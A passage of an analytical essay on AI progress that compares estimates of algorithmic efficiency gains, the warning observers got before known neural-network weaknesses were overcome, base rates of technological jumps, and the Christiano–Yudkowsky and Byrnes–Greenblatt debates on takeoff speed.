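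The gains depended heavily on the test. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. This was a very large improvement in one respect, so it doesn't measure overall progress. If it did, this one inexpensive training stage would outweigh everything in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's estimate of about 10 for reasoning training has the same limitation, because it comes from particular tests.

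### Sixtyfold a year

The highest widely discussed estimate measures how quickly the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher divided an index that averages ten tests into levels. For each level, Scher drew a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training computation than any before. The weighted average of the slopes was a 57-fold reduction a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

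The lines often rest on only a few models. One level gave a factor of 30,000 a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 had used an enormous amount of computation and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with much less about a week later, without any great discovery in between. Leaving out Grok 3 and a large Llama model lowered the average factor to 44 but left the median at 16. A commenter also pointed out that newer models may have had more practice on the tests, and that reasoning models do well partly by using more computation per answer, which Scher's method doesn't count.

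Catching up with the best models is also easier than improving on them, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training computation, but it could not have been trained without BERT. A rate of 60-fold a year therefore measures how fast abilities spread to developers with smaller budgets, and it could be high even in a year when the best models hardly improved.

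### Why the rates disagree

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people have been using one name for several different things. Steven Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, divides progress into five kinds:

- *Better learning algorithms*, including architecture and optimizers. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, Byrnes guesses that these have been worth a factor of about 10 since 2018.
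- *Methods that make long context windows practical*, such as YaRN and smaller key-value caches. Byrnes thinks they matter a lot but can't put a number on them.
- *Engineering for particular hardware*, which has a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
- *Better data*, including distillation.
- *Changes that aren't really about efficiency*, such as training on human feedback, reasoning, and handling images.

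On this view, the rate from Ho and colleagues mostly reflects one old invention used at growing scale, and Amodei's figure may count some progress twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more chips, and communication delays reduce the figure to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they could fairly call that improvement a multiplier of 1.5. But anyone who has already counted the new chips as extra computation should not count this gain again.

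Byrnes checked the scheme against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2, which cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. Because Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that the scheme is possible.

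An experiment has since supported the emphasis on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. With $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7. All the recipes were for Transformers, so the comparison again leaves out the largest change. Patel and Han think that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do, and that newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

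The estimates then look less contradictory:

| Estimate | What it tracks | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy question tests, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Speedrun, by Gundlach | Loss at one small size, since GPT-2 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss at the growing scale of notable models | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss across published models | about 3 |
| Amodei | One company's finds, including engineering | about 4 |
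| Scher | Cheapest model to match a test score | 16 to 60 |

### A gap can close without moving the average

Two changes supplied 88% of the gain, but that gain is measured by average prediction error, which most of the weaknesses in the earlier cases barely affect. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a long sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, on those tokens. If it learns to add perfectly, its average loss falls by 0.000023. According to the fitted curve, a Transformer whose loss is 1 above the floor could get the same reduction from about 0.025% more computation, so learning to add perfectly counts as a compute-equivalent gain of 1.00025.

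On a test made up only of long sums, the gain might be undefined. If the old model could not have learned to add with any amount of extra computation, there is no $C'$ to put in the formula.

Several repairs described earlier fit this pattern. Widening the range of one value let DeltaNet solve parity, but the largest language model with that change did no better on standard tests. Sharing keys and values between attention units made long context windows practical, but Josephson lists its training gain as 1, meaning no gain. Conversely, switching to the Transformer brought the largest efficiency gain on record but did not solve forgetting or vulnerability to adversarial images.

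A few large changes can account for most of the total gain in efficiency even if small changes fix most individual weaknesses. How much a fixed budget will buy in five years depends heavily on whether another change as large as the Transformer is coming. But the total gain is nearly useless for predicting whether models will soon stop failing at a specific task.

The two kinds of progress depend on each other. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only very large models, and reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some of the training problems. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, though no one has measured the effect cleanly. The small change that closed the reasoning gap would probably have done little for an LSTM with the same training budget.

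## How much warning observers should expect

Observers usually knew about a weakness for years before it was overcome. But in half of the cases with usable dates, they had three months or less of warning that it soon would be.

### The four dates, case by case

The last column gives the time from the first public sign of a fix to its arrival in deployed systems. A question mark means that the date depends on a judgment.

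| Case | Weakness documented | Fix first shown | In deployed systems | Demanding test passed | Documented to deployed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range memory | 1991 | June 2017 | June–October 2018? | 2018? | 27 years | 12–16 months |
| Long sentences in translation | September 2014 | September 2014 | – | 2016 | – | – |
| New word combinations (SCAN) | 2017 | 2022 | – | 2022 | – | – |
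| New word combinations (COGS) | 2020 | 2021 | – | not fully | – | – |
| Long sums, no calculator | 2019 | 2024 | by October 2026? | October 2026 | 7 years | about 2 years |
| Inputs longer than in training | July 2022 | July 2022 | September 2024? | only with written steps | 26 months | 26 months |
| Composed pictures | June 2022 | December 2024? | March 2025 | June 2025 | 33 months | 3 months |
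| Longer context windows | 2019? | June 2023 | May 2023 | – | 4 years | none |
| Reliable use of a million tokens | 2023 | – | February 2026 | partly | 2½ years | none |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 2019 | January 2022? | September 2024 | December 2024 | 5 years | 32 months |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Adversarial images | 2013 | – | – | open | 13 years so far | – |
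| Forgetting | 1989 | – | workarounds only | open | 37 years so far | – |

In the eight cases with a figure for notice, the median time from a documented weakness to deployed systems was a little over three years. Four of the eight gave a year or more of notice and four gave three months or less, so the average notice would be typical of almost none of them.

Several rows would change with different dates. For composed pictures, the fix is dated to when Imagen 3 passed three of the five prompts. If DALL·E 3's two passes in January 2024 were enough, the notice would be 14 months. The first Transformer language models were research releases, and no test at the time isolated their memory. The date for long inputs, September 2024, is when the first reasoning model came out, but the evidence that such models can handle these tasks comes from GPT-5. The newest models could add long numbers by October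 2026, and may have been able to for some time before that.

The ARC-AGI-1 row shows the longest warning, but its start date is the least reliable. Chain of thought was public in January 2022, but nobody could have known then that training on it would solve these puzzles. Someone who waited until a neural network did well on the puzzles had a few months' warning at most. The other rows have the same problem, because we recognize the first sign of a fix only after the fix has worked. At the time, it was one proposal among many, so people usually had less usable warning than the table shows.

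### Old news about weaknesses

Even the first kind of notice is less reliable than it seems, because research papers mostly describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models. The median age of the models at publication rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. Over two thirds of the 2026 studies tested models that were at least a year old. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in about a third of those 531 days.

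Medicine shows the same trend. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family a study named and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that increase is automatic, since a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter. Researchers did switch to newer models, but too slowly to stop the lag from growing. If they had kept the mix of model families they used in 2023, it would have reached almost 33 months.

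A new paper about a weakness may therefore describe one that current models no longer have. The release date of the tested model is a better guide than the paper's date, and a quick test of a current model is better than either.

### What makes the notice long or short

A fix spreads fastest when it requires no training. "Let's think step by step" worked on models that people were already using, and OpenAI tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. Stretching a position encoding took at most 1,000 training steps. But Abacus embeddings would have to be added before an expensive training run, and the leading models of 2025 still made the mistakes that these embeddings prevent. Forecasters therefore get the least warning of the changes that are easiest to make.

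The amount of warning also depends on whether the fix works in small models. Anyone with one graphics card could test Abacus embeddings, so the idea became public early. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only very large models, which few organizations had in 2022. But a success in a small model may not carry over to a large one, as MiniMax found with its hybrids. Small experiments therefore tend to give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

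The third factor is whether laboratories publish. Anthropic did not explain its first 100,000-token window or the jump in Claude Opus 4.6's scores on long texts, so outsiders had no warning of them. Some laboratories reveal even less. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $3 billion and that little else was known about it.

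Some people want more secrecy for the sake of safety. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) asked researchers not to publish ideas that could bring transformative AI closer. If researchers complied, progress might slow a little, but outsiders would lose their main source of early warning.

Gradual releases give observers back some of this time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported the model's scores on September 30, when Google had given only selected users access. The model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, 23 points more than Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line. However, GPT-6 Astra already had the same score, and one of Google's Flash models was only 12 points behind. An observer who follows a single company will see more large jumps than one who follows the whole field.

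### How often technologies jump

The AI cases are few, so some researchers have looked at other technologies. The largest such study is by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. It measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived:

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

Here $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last data point. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), progress runs at two units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 units in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

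By 2020 the project had studied 37 trends, or 38 by another of its counts. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that brought over a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
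- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- intercontinental missiles
- a superconductor called YBa₂Cu₃O₇

About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, but the average rate was only 0.001 jumps a year per trend. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But they studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed some jumps.

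The stories behind the jumps are more useful here than the rate. Planes had been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the Atlantic speed record rose about fourfold because it reflected those earlier gains for the first time. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, by watching rockets improve faster than planes. With superconductors, observers had about a year of notice. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 an unexpected kind of material reached roughly that temperature, and in 1987 a related one passed 90.

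Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what people measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages shorter than about 1,400 words. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 improved far more at finding passages than at reasoning across a whole text.

AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet won in 2012. But ten years is a very high threshold for a fast-moving field. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 for an OpenAI model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July, or about 1.8 points a month. At that rate, the next 54.9 points would have taken 30 months. They took two, and the score reached 62.7% in September, a little over two years early. Few people would call that gradual, yet it is far below the ten-year threshold. The low base rate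 of century-sized jumps is therefore weak evidence about whether an ability will appear between one model and the next.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 19 jumps were big. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, about 8% of technologies have had a large, clear jump. For a technology that jumps at all, the chance of a jump was roughly 1% a year, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later.

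For AI, Sempere guessed a 30% chance that such a jump ever happens, and a 2% chance each year if it does. Multiplying the two gives an initial chance of 0.6% a year, or about 5% over a decade. Sempere called the adjustment unprincipled and noted that the numbers might apply only while humans do the research.

This sample has its own problems. Sempere mostly read encyclopedia articles and made quick judgments, and someone interested in jumps may see too many. A researcher from AI Impacts added that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it can include a jump even if most of them progressed smoothly. Another reader objected to the whole exercise because progress that looks smooth to a few specialists can still surprise everyone else.

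### Will a weaker version come first?

Using base rates means treating AI like any other technology. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that there are specific reasons to expect gradual progress. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over this side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson.

Christiano argues that if a company could raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that merely transformed it, and earned six months of enormous profits. Since many groups are looking for such opportunities, someone will take that earlier step, and someone else the one before it. In a 2018 essay, Christiano turned this argument into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

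On this view, sudden progress is easiest where few people have tried. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Christiano attributed much of DeepMind's progress in the board game Go to a large team entering a field that had seen little investment. An industry that has spent trillions of dollars on research should have fewer easy gains left. He expected coding assistants, for example, to start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened.

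Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, accepts that earlier versions will exist but denies that they must have had a proportionate effect. A nuclear chain reaction shows why. If each neutron leads to $k$ new ones, then after $n$ rounds their number is

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

With $k = 0.999$, the reaction shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. With $k = 1.001$, it grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical, but only the second is useful or dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. He also points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

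Yudkowsky's favorite example is evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans but can't build spaceships, so he argues that a fairly small change must have opened up many abilities at once. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas companies will look for useful abilities as early as they can. Yudkowsky answers that the change exists whether or not anyone was looking for it, and that AI researchers could come across something similar.

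Neither side could settle the matter with recent AI results. In October 2021, Yudkowsky mentioned one such result as slight evidence for Christiano's view. Two weeks later, he brought up EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). He thought that this result, if true, refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that precursors will exist but disagree about how long before the main event they will appear. Yudkowsky thinks it might be five days rather than five years. In the AI cases, it was mostly months or a few years. The Transformer, which Yudkowsky suggested as an example of a key insight, fits Christiano's account quite well, since attention had already been improving recurrent translators for three years. AI progress in mathematics has also had intermediate steps. Clark dates AI's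 silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad to July 2024 and its gold to July 2025.

But these cases are weak tests of Yudkowsky's main claim. A chain reaction in AI research would mean that closing one gap let a system quickly close all the others, and that didn't happen in any of them.

### A successor that few people notice

Steven Byrnes thinks the important advance will come from outside language models. He sees the human cortex as proof that a fairly simple learning algorithm, not yet discovered, is enough for general intelligence. People with the same basic brain design went from chipping stone to building rockets. He guesses that an AI with such an algorithm would need about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. He expects that going from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research,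 done over zero to two calendar years.

Most of the work would therefore happen before outsiders thought it mattered. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would attract little money or attention until it did something language models couldn't, and by then it would be nearly finished. The research might even be public, but in papers about toy models, which only specialists would read.

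Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, finds this unlikely for several reasons. Early versions of the algorithm would be inefficient, so a large company would probably get one to work on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models or train it partly on human text, and either would make progress smoother. Even in chess and Go, computers took years to go from matching good human players to surpassing the best. Greenblatt expects AI in general to take between six months and a few years to make the corresponding advance, though perhaps as long as a decade.

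Byrnes doubts that the parts can be combined. Byrnes thinks language models already use the brain's other tricks where they help, and that the missing part is the cortex's algorithm itself. Imitation might interfere with that algorithm. The amount of warning therefore depends largely on whether a half-finished version of the new method would be useful. Attention was useful inside recurrent networks before it replaced them, which supports Greenblatt's view. But this is only one precedent, and the Transformer resembles earlier networks much more than Byrnes's algorithm would resemble the Transformer.

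The two estimates of how much warning to expect overlap more than the argument suggests, since both allow for something between six months and two years. The larger disagreement is about what the world will look like by then, because Greenblatt expects AI to have already automated much of AI research.

Thane Ruthenis made a different case for a long wait followed by a short warning. In early 2025 Ruthenis argued that no known method would lead to general intelligence. Reinforcement learning would make models reliable at certain tasks, mainly those with easily checked answers, but they would fail at others. Each new reasoning model could follow a problem a little further, at steeply rising cost, without learning a general way to reason. Ruthenis doubted that models were as capable as claimed, because they needed so much special software and training to be useful. Ruthenis expected someone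 to find the missing idea within about 5 to 15 years, and a catastrophe to follow less than a year later unless something prevented it.

One critic replied that even the Transformer barely shows up in a graph of the best models' prediction error over time. The rate of improvement changed by less than a factor of two, whereas a takeover within a year would need about a factor of eight. The next major invention might likewise speed up progress without causing a visible break in the trend.

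Events since then count against the stronger parts of Ruthenis's argument. Ruthenis had allowed for unpredictable consequences if AI solved mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 20 months later. Proofs are easy to check, so this success still fits the idea that progress depends on checkable answers. Success at the ARC-AGI-3 games fits it less well, because the games come without instructions or a stated goal. Practice on similar games may explain some of the scores, but a model that fails outside its training tasks shouldn't score nearly 100%.

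Byrnes refined a similar position in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. Byrnes regretted the word "plateau", because language models may improve for years and still lack something essential, just as chess programs keep improving but will never take over the world. In 2023 Byrnes argued that such a gap would be no reason to relax, because 10 or 20 years are enough to invent a new method, refine it and scale it up. A lasting weakness in language models is therefore poor evidence about when a different kind of AI will arrive.

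### Nine years since the Transformer

How soon might a successor appear? Scott Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses only the age of the current design. Suppose the Transformer will lead for $T$ years in total and has led for $a$ so far. If we know nothing about where we are in that period, the fraction that has passed, $a/T$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The lead lasts more than $t$ further years if $T > a + t$, which is the same as $a/T < a/(a+t)$. So

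$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Transformer. With $a = 9$ and $t = 3$, it gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. In general, the chance is 25% over a period one third as long as the earlier advance's current age. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, reaches 25% in a little over five years.

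The assumption that we know nothing about where we are is doubtful, and one way to test it is to use a different one. Suppose major advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, so that the time since the last one doesn't matter. If there were $m$ advances in $Y$ years, the chance of another within three years is $1 - e^{-3m/Y}$. Alexander's own list of milestones gives very different answers, depending on what counts:

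| Advances counted | Number and period | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the Transformer | 2 in 59 years, since 1967 | 10% |
| The Transformer | 1 in 16 years, since 2010 | 17% |
| The Transformer, human-feedback training and chain of thought | 3 in 16 years, since 2010 | 43% |

Alexander's 25% is within this range, but the estimate depends more on what counts as an equal advance than on the formula. The first two rows apply if only a new architecture counts, and the third applies if a new training stage counts too.

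The Transformer's age isn't the only evidence about how long the wait for a new architecture will be. Alexander argues that even if the easiest discoveries are gone, the number of researchers has grown enough to make up for it. Sutskever expects a new "age of research" from 2026 onward, after five years in which companies mainly scaled up. Both points suggest a shorter wait. But Alexander also argues that companies won't risk a new design while the current one keeps improving with scale, which suggests a longer wait.

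The estimate is for when someone will invent the successor, and people will start using it some time after that. ChatGPT came out five years after the Transformer. Alexander expects the next delay to be much shorter, because most of those years were spent building up computing power that companies now have.

### Is AI-assisted research shortening the lags?

The three versions of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, 16 months and six months. With each version, companies had more computing power, better models to start from and more reason to train for the test. AI may also have shortened these times by speeding up the research behind such gains, but three durations aren't enough to tell whether it did.

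More direct evidence from late 2026 is mixed. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

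AI agents can do some of the work of overcoming a weakness in neural networks, as one did when it wrote addition into two models' weights. They should shorten the time needed to try a known idea, especially when each test takes little compute. They help less when the delay comes from a company waiting for its next big training run or from the lack of a trusted test.

If these tools do shorten lags, the first sign of a fix will come sooner after people find the weakness, and deployment will come sooner after that sign. Observers could then see more fixes coming but have less time to prepare for each.

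### Signs to track

A model's error rate per step often falls before its test score improves. On a task with 1,000 steps, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong almost never finishes without a mistake. At 0.1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.01% about 90%. The score on the whole task looks flat and then rises sharply while the error rate falls steadily, so tracking the error rate would give observers much more warning. But these figures assume independent errors, and an average can hide a mistake that the model makes every time in one rare situation.

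*Results with extra software* show what a model can already do under better conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, existing models with added software came close to a perfect score on the public games. Two months later, a model that kept its reasoning did as well on the official test. But ARC Prize's own trial showed that software that works on one game can fail completely on another.

*Several groups having the same idea* is a sign that a solution is near. Kaiokendev and Meta found position interpolation within days of each other, and two teams invented the digit numbering used in Abacus embeddings. Before the Transformer, several translation groups had been trying to get rid of recurrence. But researchers can agree on a repair that companies don't use, as happened with Abacus embeddings. Adoption in one large open model is a stronger sign, though it gives less warning.

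*A gap between what two companies can do* is a warning for the slower one's customers, because once one company has an ability, observers should expect others to follow, even if nobody has published the method. DeepSeek came close to both o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 within months. However, observers can mistake a difference in testing for a difference in ability, as with DeepSeek's and Anthropic's conflicting scores for Opus 4.6.

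Skeptics who change their minds get a lot of attention, but they are usually reacting to progress that has already happened. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described companies building separate training tasks for skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this would make no sense if models were close to learning like people. Eleven months later, Patel moved to a much shorter forecast, largely because of what AI had achieved in mathematics by then.

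Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. A laboratory that stops publishing may have found something valuable or have nothing to show. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, which shows that investors believe in its founder, but not how close it is to a result. If Byrnes is right about where the next advance will come from, the useful evidence may be in an obscure paper with a toy model, among thousands of others that lead nowhere.
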